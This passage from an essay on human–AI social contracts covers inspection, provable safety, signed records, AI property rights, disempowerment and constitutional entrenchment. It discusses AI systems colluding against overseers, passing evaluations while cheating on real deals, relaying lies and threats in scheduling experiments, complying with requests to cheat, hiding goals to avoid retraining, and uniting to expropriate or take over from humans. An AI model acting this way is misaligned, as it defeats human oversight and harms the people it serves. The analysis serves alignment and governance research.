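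A player choosing between these two programs does better with DUPOC whatever the other player chooses. If both players see this, they both choose DUPOC and cooperate, whereas applying the same reasoning to actions leads them both to break the rule.

Critch and colleagues think human institutions could use mutual inspection to help them cooperate. Two companies that are each willing to cooperate once they know the other will could inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a statement that both are going to cooperate. The statement would contain no penalty, but it would assure each company that the other will cooperate. Institutions that get along only because neither understands the other should be more careful about allowing inspections, since they may find proof that the other is about to defect.

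### What a neural network's weights reveal

The programs in these proofs are a few lines long, whereas a large AI model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, none of which is labelled as a goal. Anyone with the weights can run the model and watch what it does, but its behaviour can vary greatly with its instructions, and nobody can try every input. In *Provably safe systems*, even Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), who have high hopes for mathematical proof, think that language models are far too messy inside to verify easily.

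Partial inspection may achieve nothing. Suppose A and B can each always replace a program that follows the rule with one that breaks it, without changing anything the other can observe. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes are then the same as if neither could see the other's program at all. For example, B might test A's system on 1,000 invented deals. These tests deter cheating only if the system cannot distinguish them from real deals, because otherwise it can pass all 1,000 and cheat on the first real one.

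Copies of the same model can use Tennenholtz's matching program if they can compare their weights, instructions and surrounding software, even if they don't understand what they are comparing. Humans have no such files to compare, so this kind of openness could help AI systems trust one another while leaving people out.

Revealing their workings to one another could also help parties collude. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a game in which cooperation represented collusion against an overseer, and found that agents cooperated more when they knew more about one another. Parties should therefore reveal their workings to enforcers before they reveal them to one another.

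An AI system can be easier to inspect if it has to act through ordinary code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models wrote short programs to play games for them and could read their opponents' earlier programs. Agents told to deceive, including through their code, did not do much better than their opponents. This protection works only if the agent cannot act outside the code.

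The researchers also tested how well 12 models understood 239 programs that people had written. The best model was right 88 percent of the time about whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. Scrambling all the names in the code lowered its accuracy only to 84 percent. Current models would probably do better, but 88 percent is far too low for accusations. In the earlier population of 10,000, a test that misjudged 12 percent of honest agents and 12 percent of dishonest ones would accuse 88 guilty agents and 1,188 innocent ones.

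### Proof instead of trust

Tegmark and Omohundro propose that powerful machines run only software that comes with a proof of safety. A proof may be very hard to find, but a simple, reliable program can check it with little computation, and no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Humans could therefore let an AI system they don't trust write both the software and the proof. Humans would decide, with AI help, what requirements the software had to meet, and the hardware would not run anything without a valid proof.

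In one example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus. Neither the design software nor the machine that makes DNA would produce it without proof that it was harmless. Neural networks would help to discover and write the software in this scheme, but the software itself would generally not be a neural network.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects several earlier objections to guarantees of this kind. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof about the real world relies on current physics, which may turn out to be wrong. He also suspects that any general AI system with provably stable goals would need an infeasible amount of computing power. The uncertainty about physics matters more for a promise never to harm anybody than for a limit on software, such as a rule that an agent may not spend more than 1,000 a day.

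A proof is also only as good as the requirement it addresses. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to write a formal requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They say that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A computer protected by that code could meet the requirement, because anyone who guessed the code would have valid credentials.

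Deception is especially hard to rule out by proof because it depends on what is true outside the software and on what somebody else believes. A proof can show that a program reports exactly what a thermometer measured, but not that nobody held a match to the thermometer. The hardware requirement binds only those who use compliant chips, so somebody has to control the chip factories. This conflicts with Omohundro's aim of a contract that does not depend on one powerful enforcer.

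Later work has made the assumptions more explicit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 framework by Tegmark, Omohundro and 15 others, calls for a model of the world as well as a safety requirement and a way to verify it. It allows for limits on the probability of harm when certainty is impossible. Proof-checking software is also becoming more useful in research on agents. Duclaux and colleagues used it to check their results about DUPOC and CUPOD, and refuted one of the worked examples in the earlier paper. But these proofs are about very small programs, and nobody has come close to proving that a general-purpose AI system is honest.

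### Signed records and later judgment

Even a provably honest agent can pass on a lie. Chugh and colleagues tested whether a scheduling agent would get a slot by falsely telling another agent that an appointment in the other's calendar had been cancelled. The models refused when asked directly to lie, but when a dishonest user presented the cancellation to his agent as fact, the agent passed it on. Inspecting the agent for dishonest goals would not have detected the lie, because it came from the user.

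The trick worked in every run where all the agents used GPT-5.4. It worked less often when one agent used Claude Opus 4.8, but this comparison favours Opus because the researchers had refined the attack on GPT-5.4. Some agents realised that nobody had confirmed the cancellation but still changed their calendars. Pressure also worked in some runs, including ones where a student's agent threatened to report a professor for discrimination unless he gave up a prior commitment.

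Chugh and colleagues propose that each agent have a filter that checks whether a sender has the authority to make a claim. A student's agent could then ask for a meeting but could not cancel somebody else's seminar. They also propose that every agent keep a signed, tamper-evident record of its conversations. One way is to store in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that an altered message no longer matches its fingerprint. The signatures show who sent each message.

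Suppose a student's agent announces that a seminar is cancelled, and the seminar goes ahead. The record proves what the agent sent and when, but not whether the student knew the announcement was false. To decide that, a judge would need outside evidence, such as the notice the student claims to have read. If the judge found that the student had lied, an institution could revoke the agent's credentials, and other agents' filters would reject its messages. The researchers have not tested this design, and they leave open who would write the rules.

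A delayed penalty deters a liar only if he cares enough about the future when he decides whether to lie. If a case takes ten rounds and his discount factor is 0.9, a penalty of 40 is worth only about 14 to him at that point. If he also keeps his gain of 10, auditors would have to check 72 percent of statements to deter him, compared with 25 percent if the penalty were immediate. Enforcers can avoid much of this problem by holding a deposit from the start and freezing disputed gains.

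Anyone who could read a full record of everybody's conversations would be as powerful as an inspector who sees everything. Besides limited monitoring, Omohundro's slides suggest "provably limited escrow agents". Such a program could receive confidential data from both sides, answer one agreed question and reveal nothing else. For instance, it could confirm to a buyer that a seller has the 500 units he is offering, without revealing the seller's suppliers or costs. But the parties have to choose the questions in advance, and a seller could still lie about anything they left out.

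### Lying through a machine

A user who gives his agent a false fact does not have to tell the lie directly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that this distance makes people more willing to cheat. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and received one US cent for every point they reported. An honest report would earn 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

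Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others gave a machine instructions for doing so.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could ask for profit without spelling out the lie. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked more of it from machines than from people. But about half of the human agents refused requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while language models overwhelmingly complied. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it.

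The models ranged from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current ones may behave differently. The finding about the dial is more likely to last, because it concerns what people ask for. That finding does not mean that delegation always makes people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports the opposite effect in a game where a group has to avoid a shared loss. Han and colleagues still list delegation's effect on honesty and cooperation as an open question.

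An auditor can catch large lies about the die rolls more easily than small ones. An honest person rolls ten sixes in a row about once in 60 million tries, so a participant who reports them is almost certainly lying. A participant who adds half a point per roll on average gains only 5 cents over ten rolls, which is within the normal variation of honest rolls. An auditor would need many more rolls to detect this.

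For a hybrid of a person and an AI agent, it is better to audit the instructions as well as the results. A signed record could include what the owner told the agent to do. An owner who wanted false reports would then have to ask for them on the record or leave evidence that he had set the agent's goal to profit.

### Why an AI system would believe a human promise

Humans also deceive AI systems, sometimes for good reasons. Developers invent emergencies and make fictional offers to test how a model responds, and a model with information about this practice may treat a genuine promise as another test. Giving models false information can also hurt people. Anthropic's models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation when they broke into real organisations.

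Suppose a company promises an AI system computing time that the system values at 100 if it admits to a hidden goal. If the system confesses, the company will retrain it, which the system counts as a loss of 20. Confessing is worthwhile for the system only if it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance that the company will keep its promise. If 99 out of 100 such offers are tests with no real reward, the promise has an expected value of only 1.

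Even a sincere offer faces the commitment problem, since the company has less reason to pay once it has the confession. A human employee could sue for the money, but an AI system at present cannot. The system would also struggle to judge the company's honesty from its own experience, because the company controls much of what the system sees and remembers. The company could even train the system to be trusting, which would make the company's promises more effective but no more reliable.

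Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems contracts that courts will enforce, while humans can still refuse to do so. In 2025, the researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested that companies adopt a public honesty policy. For example, a company could reserve a special phrase for when it is telling a model the truth, and still run fictional tests without the phrase. However, a single lie using the phrase would destroy its credibility, and so could a leak that let outsiders imitate the company.

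Reputation alone may not be enough to protect a valuable promise. Suppose a company with a discount factor of 0.9 would save 100 today by breaking a promise to an AI system, and the trust of its AI systems is worth 10 in each later round. The company will break the promise, because that future trust is worth only 90 today. An escrow agent removes this incentive if the company irrevocably deposits the 100 before the system confesses. Tegmark and Omohundro's provable contracts would go further by having secure hardware release the promised computing time as soon as the system met the agreed conditions.

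The system would still need a way to verify that the escrow agent existed and held the payment. A message on the company's servers would not prove this, because the company could have written it. An independent trustee with a separate channel to the system would be more convincing, but the company would have to allow that channel before it knew what the system might confess.

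## Protecting human rights and property when humans are weaker

An escrow agent can help an AI system trust a human promise. Once AI systems are the stronger side, humans will need similar assurance about the systems' promises and may have no way to enforce them.

Hume thought that justice has no place in such a relationship. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that rules about property are useful when goods are scarce enough to be worth dividing, but not so scarce that people must grab whatever keeps them alive. The rules also require a rough equality, in which each side can make the other regret a breach. He therefore thought that only compassion would protect rational creatures too weak to resist us.

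Hume compared this situation to our treatment of animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to see that relationship the same way, and to abandon justice and even humanity. He also wrote that men in many countries kept women in something like slavery. Men were strong enough to maintain this tyranny if they stayed united, but women could often win over individual men and break the alliance. If humans become weaker than AI systems, their safety may likewise depend on how united those systems are.

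### Would AI systems respect human property?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems that own property would have a selfish reason to leave human property alone. If some of them took everything from humans, each system would have to wonder whether it might be next. Many would stop working and investing, so even those that took the property would find little to buy with it. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on humans having labour to sell, but Assadi's would still apply if human labour had no value.

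Assadi's main example is Alaska, which has about a trillion dollars of wealth, not counting federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they refrain mainly because the seizure would destroy trust in property rights everywhere. He also cites the Bolsheviks, who nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops between 1918 and 1921. The economy collapsed, and Lenin soon had to retreat from these policies.

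The more humans own, the more tempting it is to seize their property. Suppose AI systems own 90 percent of all wealth and humans own 10 percent. Taking the human share would raise the AI systems' share from 90 to 100. But if the seizure creates a chance x that they later lose everything to one another, their expected share is only 100(1 − x), so they gain on average only if x is below 10 percent. If humans own 1 percent, x must be below 1 percent. (This calculation is not in Assadi's essay.) If he is right, humans become safer as their share falls, and the temptation is greatest at the start, when humans own almost everything.

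If AI systems can rob humans without alarming one another, x is close to zero and almost any human property is worth taking. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of superhuman AI, expects this. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI replies to arguments like Assadi's with an analogy. If you see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you don't conclude that he will steal from you. AI systems could similarly respect one another's property but not ours.

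MIRI also expects AI systems to have ways of building trust that humans can't use. They might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third system to represent them both. Humans couldn't propose a trustworthy design for such a system or recognise one that would cheat them. MIRI compares a future in which humans own most of the property to a city where the law gives mice most of the property and the right to make all the big decisions. The humans in that city would end up in charge, though nobody could predict when or how the revolution would happen.

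The abstract of an Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), gives another reason for doubt. People value the rule of law partly because they have limited memories, show favouritism and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value it.

Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a system that several parties build together. If AI systems still have to predict what others will do from their past behaviour, they have reason to worry about a partner that has robbed humans. He also thinks differences in skill need not lead to theft within one legal system. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it does not take his stock.

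Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI system becomes powerful enough to ignore all the others. He put the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", which could produce such a system, at 5 to 10 percent. The estimate depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do the research, better software also increases research effort, so progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Assadi gave about even odds that r had recently been above 1, but he expected it to be lower during an explosion because there would be no time to build more chips or gather new data from outside.

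He also worries that AI systems might unite against humans if humans deny them rights, as slaves have done against free people. He thinks giving AI systems property would make alliances between particular humans and AI systems more natural. It would also give companies a commercial reason to solve the alignment problem, because an AI system with a right to its wages would repay its training costs only if it wanted to.

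### What stronger groups have done

History includes many agreements between strong and weak groups. The table includes three cases that Assadi discusses, along with Alaska.

| Weaker side | What the stronger side did | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alaskans | Left their property alone | Shared citizenship, law and votes in Congress |
| Indian princes under the British Crown | Let many keep their thrones and lands | The princes helped to govern, and another revolt would have been costly |
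| Cherokees | Took their land despite treaties | The land was valuable and the Cherokees could not hold it by force |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Took their land and exiled most survivors | They could no longer resist, and the settlers did not need them |

The East India Company annexed several princely states in India before the rebellion of 1857. The Crown then took over from the Company and promised to honour the princes' treaties. Assadi notes that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The British had recently seen that the princes and their subjects could harm them, so Hume's condition of rough equality partly held.

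The Cherokee case counts against Assadi's argument. The Cherokees had taken up settled farming, as Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged, and adopted a written constitution. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia nevertheless gave their land to white citizens by lottery. In 1838 the US army forced most of the remaining Cherokees to move west, and thousands died.

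Assadi blames the removal on racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers out. He also argues that it hurt the United States by making other tribes less willing to trust American offers and by worsening later wars. But white Americans kept buying land and investing. They could see which group the state had excluded, so they did not fear that Georgia would raffle off their farms next. Assadi's argument requires a collapse of trust among the strong, but the harm came from other weak groups that had reason to fight harder.

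He regards Tasmania as the clearest case in which total expropriation was rational, and says that the settlers had nobody to negotiate with. The second claim is doubtful. George Augustus Robinson, a government agent, persuaded many of the surviving Aboriginal people to leave the Tasmanian mainland in the early 1830s. In 1846 a group of exiles petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had kept their part of an agreement with Robinson and the governor.

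The four cases fit MIRI's reply better than Assadi's argument, because strong groups could rob outsiders and still respect property among themselves. They were more likely to keep their promises when the weak were useful, could fight back or had a say in the same political institutions. The Cherokees adopted the strong side's way of life, but that was not enough to protect them because they had no votes in the Georgia legislature or in Congress. All four cases are between groups of people, so they cannot establish what AI systems would do.

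Assadi's advice to mix humans and AI systems in the same institutions may still help, because it makes the two groups' property harder to separate. If both own shares in the same companies, for example, an AI system that wrecks a company also hurts other AI systems. But the AI system could cancel only the human shares if it knew which shares humans owned. A public list of verified humans would make that easy, which is one more reason for personhood credentials to keep their holders' accounts unlinkable.

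### When secure property is not enough

Even perfectly secure property rights protect only what a person already has. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve while everyone obeys the law. He described a person's entitlement as the range of goods they can legally obtain by using or exchanging what they own, including their labour, or by claiming public benefits. A famine can occur if many people's entitlements shrink, even if there is enough food.

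Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. By his figures, the food supply was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers, who could no longer afford it. Some historians think the shortage was worse than Sen believed, but his account of who died is hard to dispute. The victims were mostly rural people who depended on wages or selling goods and services, and the law protected the shops that had food they couldn't buy.

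AI systems could price humans out of food in the same way by bidding for land and energy. Suppose a retired woman's investments pay her 100 a month and her food costs 40. Her income grows by 5 percent a year, but competition for land and energy raises food prices by 15 percent a year. After ten years she can only just afford her food, and after eleven she can't, although nobody has taken any of her property.

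Something similar can happen to humanity's share of wealth. Holdings that grow by 5 percent a year are 2.65 times larger after 20 years. If the economy grows by 30 percent a year, it is 190 times larger after the same period, and the holdings' share of it has fallen to about 1.4 percent of its original size. The owner may be able to buy many more manufactured goods, which could become very cheap. But if land prices rise in line with the economy, holdings that could buy 100 hectares at the start will buy only 1.4 hectares after 20 years. A small share is also a disadvantage in any contest that goes to the highest bidder, such as lobbying.

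Humans could avoid most of this decline by owning assets that grow as fast as the economy. If their investments and the economy both grow 30 percent a year, and they spend 5 percent of their total each year, they would still have 36 percent of their original share after 20 years. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that an economy productive enough to make human skills worthless would also pay extraordinary returns on capital. But people without capital would get none of these returns, and the *World Inequality Report 2022* estimated that the poorest half of humanity owned only about 2 percent of all wealth.

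### What upholds each right

An AI system might respect a human right because it gains from trade, fears retaliation, finds an entrenched rule too hard to change, or cares about people. An entrenched rule is one that has been made harder to change than ordinary rules. These reasons do not protect every right equally well.

| Right | What helps to uphold it today | What changes when humans are weaker |
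|---|---|---|
| Life | Law, morality and the value of people's work | Their work may be worth less than the resources they use |
| Subsistence | Wages, family and public benefits | Wages may disappear, and benefits depend on taxing AI systems |
| Privacy | Law and the cost of watching people | Watching becomes very cheap |
| Political voice | Rulers' need for soldiers, officials and taxpayers | Machines can do all of this work |

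Trade protects a person's life and subsistence only while they have something to sell. Comparative advantage gives human work some value, but not necessarily enough to live on. Deterrence can help people who own nothing if it protects everyone. For example, humans who could disable chip factories could demand food for the poor as well as respect for the property of the rich. But they would have to care enough about the poor to risk a conflict over them, and the threat would weaken once AI systems could protect the factories.

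The remaining protections are entrenched rules and the AI systems' values. A constitution might guarantee everybody food, shelter and medical care, whatever they own. But somebody must enforce that guarantee when the stronger side would rather use the resources for something else. If AI systems enforce it, the guarantee depends on their values or on whether another system can stop them from violating it.

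Property and trade offer even less protection for privacy. Bostrom and Shulman note that an AI system might build an accurate model of a person's thoughts from behaviour that anyone can observe. It would not have to enter his home or take his data, and he might never know. A rule to protect privacy would have to limit what the system infers or how it uses those inferences, and an enforcer might have to inspect the system's computers.

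Bostrom and Shulman suggest an AI inspector that has full access to private hardware, reports only whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the inspection. Its code could be public so that everyone could check it. This might protect people's privacy, but the value of that protection depends on who defines a crime, since a tyrant could use the same inspector to look for dissidents.

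People have long had a political voice partly because rulers needed their cooperation. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could survive very powerful AI, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that governments have always relied on people being willing to pay taxes and to work as soldiers, police officers and officials. He worries that a state with autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres would need far less cooperation. People could then keep their votes but have nothing to bargain with if a ruler ignored the result.

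States that live on oil revenue are a partial comparison, because they depend less on their citizens' work. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to make governments less democratic, though Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this a decade later. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it remained democratic. Its example is a reason to protect citizens' political voice before governments stop needing their work.

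Automated officials could also refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes roles obey their superiors only within the law, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. In the Moscow coup attempt of August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed. AI agents trained to follow the law might refuse similar orders.

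Training matters much more when AI systems are copies of one another. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 officers, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing and warning the public. The chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one AI system replace the officers and all decide alike, that chance rises to 99 percent. Reliable training could make refusal far more likely than it is with humans, but a flaw or a secret change could remove it from every copy at once. Law-following agents also can't save a right that the legislature has lawfully abolished.

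### Giving everyone a share

Peterson and colleagues would give people capital before their skills lose their value. They revive Inheritance Day, a 1986 proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler. On a chosen day, every living person would receive an equal, tradeable share of all the unclaimed resources in space. This would avoid both a wasteful race to occupy asteroids and the opposition that comes with taking property from existing owners. Children born later would depend on their families' shares or on gifts.

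People who need money might sell their claims too early. If a claim keeps pace with an economy growing by 30 percent a year, a claim worth 1,000 today is worth about 190,000 in 20 years. Peterson and colleagues would therefore release a small part of each claim immediately and hold the rest in trust, as parents do for young heirs. They cite Poland's privatisation, in which competing funds managed shares in state companies on behalf of 27 million people.

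Nobody has worked out how to divide space equally, because people value its resources differently. Two people can share a cake fairly if one cuts and the other chooses, but this method is much harder to extend to billions of people dividing the resources of space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also bars states from claiming territory in space, so governments would probably need a new agreement before granting titles to it.

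Even with a perfect division, people who owned nothing but a claim to an asteroid would have to sell or rent it to buy food. The buyer or tenant would need spacecraft, and would probably be an AI system or a company that relies on one. Bostrom and Shulman expect a society with access to space to outgrow the others quickly until the others are powerless against it. It might then stop paying rent. The claims would be most useful if they were worth something early on, while humans could still enforce payment, and if the money also went into assets on Earth.

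Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum shares for humanity, and are less confident about the larger ones. The first is that everyone should have a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, if no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. The third is that the humans who exist at the time of the transition should together control a significant fraction of these resources, such as 10 percent, with broad distribution.

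A minimum of one quadrillionth each for 8 billion people comes to only 0.0008 percent of the total. Dividing 10 percent equally would give each person 12,500 times as much. But even the smaller share could be enormous in absolute terms. Bostrom and Shulman imagine giving 99.99 percent of all resources to digital minds that benefit from them far more than people do, and the remaining 0.01 percent to humans. They think ordinary people might find this at least 90 percent as desirable as having everything.

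This suggests that humans don't need to keep their present share of the economy to live well. The woman in the earlier example starves because she can't afford food. She would be fine with a tiny share of a vast economy if it always covered her needs. A right to a fixed amount of food, energy and living space would therefore protect subsistence better than a right to a fixed sum of money. A percentage share is more useful for helping humans keep some influence.

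### Protections at digital speed

Any rights or property humans receive have to survive political upheavals, which could come much more often in a society of digital minds. If a country has a 1 percent chance each year of a war, revolution or mass expropriation, a person there has a 45 percent chance of living 80 years without one. If digital politics runs 100 times faster and upheavals become 100 times as frequent, the same person would face about 80 of them. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans need "ultra-stable" peace and economic protections.

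One proposal is to use "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement and whose goals could be kept the same for a very long time by exact copying. A treaty bot might, for example, stop AI companies from seizing farmland even after every human who signed the treaty had died. If both sides build the bot together, the more capable side might hide a flaw in it. The weaker side could instead design the bot and let the stronger side inspect it, but only if the weaker side has the skill to build a bot that can enforce the treaty.

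Humans can meet that condition only while they are still competent to design such a system, which is a reason to act early. But the same methods could preserve a tyranny just as well as minority rights, and a badly drafted protection could also last for a very long time.

| Proposal | What a person who owns nothing receives | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance Day | An equal share of unclaimed resources in space | Those who control spacecraft honour the claims |
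| Bostrom and Shulman's minimums | A very good life and a small share of all resources | Protections that last through rapid change |
| Entrenched human authority | A say in decisions, but no guaranteed income | Powerful states and companies accept its costs |

The first two proposals mainly secure income. Neither would stop humans from losing control over the decisions that affect them.

### Losing influence without losing property

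*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose influence without any AI system launching an attack. According to *A Rational Optimist View Of Preventing Agency Decay*, the paper's thesis is that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people to function. Companies needed workers and customers, and states needed soldiers and taxpayers. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people.

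Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that no longer depend on human workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that favour automation. Those laws would further reduce the state's reliance on human taxpayers, and AI-generated media could make the result seem normal.

Owning capital does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose Inheritance Day makes everyone a shareholder, and an AI fund manager invests the shares because it earns more than any human could. An owner can dismiss the manager but can't tell whether its advice about a replacement is good. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* describes a fear among researchers that people will become thoughtless "approvers" of what AI systems do. A supervisor with full formal authority over 1,000 decisions has about 29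 seconds for each if he has to approve them all in an eight-hour day.

Competition discourages companies from waiting for humans to decide. *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an OpenAI essay that gives Ball's own views and not the company's, describes a hypothetical business that can do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture almost without human labour. If human managers only slow it down, they and the owners have a strong incentive to step aside. When this happens at many companies, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people. Ball wants to prevent the end of human primacy, which he thinks many people in the AI industry quietly accept.

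A law could require humans to keep the final say, but it would have to cover every major economy. Suppose human-run and AI-run companies each have half of an economy. If human-run companies grow by 10 percent a year and AI-run companies by 30 percent, the human-run share falls to 3.4 percent after 20 years. If only one country enforced the law, it could end up with much less wealth and military power than its rivals, and might then be unable to protect its citizens' other rights.

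The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical report on the October lecture behind the essay, says Ball's remedies include constraints on the power of AI systems, limits on who can access information about AI and perhaps nationalising the industry. Ball would rely on agreements and incentives because he fears bans would drive dangerous development underground, as they did with drugs. The Salient objects that this could give a few companies a monopoly. People with no stake in those companies or influence over the government might then be as powerless as they would be under AI systems.

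Ball's ideal, which he calls "human chauvinism", is still more demanding than a guarantee of comfort. He argues that humans are entitled to keep directing the world because they built its civilisation. This gives AI systems a reason to leave us in charge only if they care about what humans deserve for building it. Otherwise, human authority would have to depend on law, deterrence or AI systems that do not want to rule.

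Some people would rather give up that authority. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people she has met in San Francisco see a "handover", in which humans cede control of their future to a benevolent AI system, as one of the better outcomes. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI system choose its own direction for humanity, provided that humans were satisfied it was fully aligned. If he were right about the system, it might protect life, subsistence and privacy better than any human government has.

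Teslo objects that it is unclear how humans could establish that the system was benevolent, and that nobody has explained how most of humanity would consent to its rule. The first objection matters for every right, because people who had given up control might have no remedy if they had misjudged the system. The second applies even if the system is benevolent, because people could be healthy and well fed but have no political voice. Inheritance Day and Bostrom and Shulman's minimum shares would not by themselves restore that voice.

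## Amending the contract and judging today's agreements

People need to be able to change the contract so that they can take back control from an AI system if they misjudged it, or correct bad rules if they have kept control themselves.

Even a sensible rule goes out of date. California, New York and Illinois apply their laws on advanced AI to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Like a cap on computing power, this threshold becomes looser as software improves, because equally capable models that need less computing will fall outside these laws. Moral views also change, and Omohundro's slides list slavery, torture, women's rights and animal rights as recent examples. The US Constitution originally barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban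 the import of slaves, so entrenchment protected a grave wrong for two decades. A party that has grown stronger may also no longer benefit from keeping the old terms.

A contract that is easy to change also fails, because it leaves nobody's property safe. Suppose A, B and C divide 300 by majority vote. A and B can take 150 each and leave C nothing. C can then offer A 160 and keep 140, after which B can offer C 150, keep 150 and leave A nothing. Some majority can always gain by changing the division.

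Changing rules often also weakens the incentive to follow them. In the first game about seizing resources, a party with a discount factor of 0.6 follows the rule, because the threshold is 0.5. If there is a 20 percent chance each round that the others will repeal the rule for good, the party's effective discount factor falls to 0.48, and it cheats.

Omohundro wanted "formal procedures for changing the social contract" and "formal meta-constraints for stability". A procedure sets out how a proposal becomes a rule, while a meta-constraint limits which rules the procedure can produce, for example by ruling out any amendment that removes the right to a fair hearing. In his slides, Omohundro doesn't specify which procedures or constraints to use.

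### Making rules hard to change

The simplest meta-constraint is a supermajority requirement. Suppose humans have 40 percent of the votes, AI systems have 60 percent, and an amendment needs two thirds. The AI systems cannot abolish a human right unless at least one in six human voters sides with them. If the human share falls to 30 percent, the AI systems have 70 percent and need no human votes.

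The protection ends when the human share falls to a third. If the number of human votes stays the same and the number of AI votes grows by 5 percent a year, this takes about six years. A three-quarters rule would still protect humans with 30 percent of the votes, but it would also let any group with more than a quarter of the votes block every reform, including one that humans urgently needed.

Giving each class of party a veto avoids this dependence on numbers. Belgium similarly requires certain laws to win a majority in each language group as well as two thirds overall. Under such a rule, 10 million humans could block an amendment that 100 million AI systems supported. But somebody has to decide which class a hybrid belongs to, and a company that influences millions of voters through their AI assistants may control the human veto. Vetoes also make useful reforms less likely to pass. If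 each class has an independent 80 percent chance of supporting a reform, three classes all agree 51 percent of the time and six classes only 26 percent.

A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless the parties renew it. This is useful for emergency powers, because whoever wants to keep them must win another vote, but dangerous for a right that protects the weak, because the strong can end that right by doing nothing.

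Parties can also make a right unamendable. Germany's constitution does this for human dignity and the basic principles of democracy, and its constitutional court can strike down an amendment that violates them.

| Device | How it can protect humans | When it fails | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority | Humans can block a change if they have more than a third of the votes | Their share falls to a third | Rules that will need occasional revision |
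| Veto for each class | Humans can block a change whatever their share | Someone else controls human votes or decides who counts as human | Voting rights and protections for one class |
| Sunset clause | A harmful rule expires | The expiring rule was protecting humans | Emergency powers and technical limits |
| Unamendable right | No vote can remove it | The strong ignore it, or its wording was wrong | A few basic rights |

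Each device must also apply to the provision that creates it. New Zealand requires 75 percent of members of parliament, or a referendum, to change certain election rules. But that requirement does not apply to the section that imposes it, so a simple majority could repeal the section and then change the rules.

A voting rule lets everyone see when a change to the contract is illegitimate, although it cannot restrain a party strong enough to ignore the result. If AI systems with 60 percent of the votes claimed to have passed an amendment that needed two thirds, any party could check the count. Parties that wanted to protect their own rights would then know when to resist together, just as buyers need a public list of wrongs before they can organise a boycott.

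In Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity, agents write rules about budgets, deadlines and the quality of work, but only humans can change the foundational rules, the minimum deposits and the thresholds at which software freezes an agent. Software checks each new law against the foundational rules before it takes effect. Such a check is practical for a spending limit, but nobody knows how to write a program that reliably checks whether a law violates human dignity. Agents also cannot veto changes to the foundational rules, so they have little reason to rely on any promise humans make in them.

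### When a party replaces itself

An AI system may have rewritten itself or built a successor by the time it has to keep a promise. Omohundro expected AI systems to want to improve themselves, and to do it carefully because each change affects their entire future.

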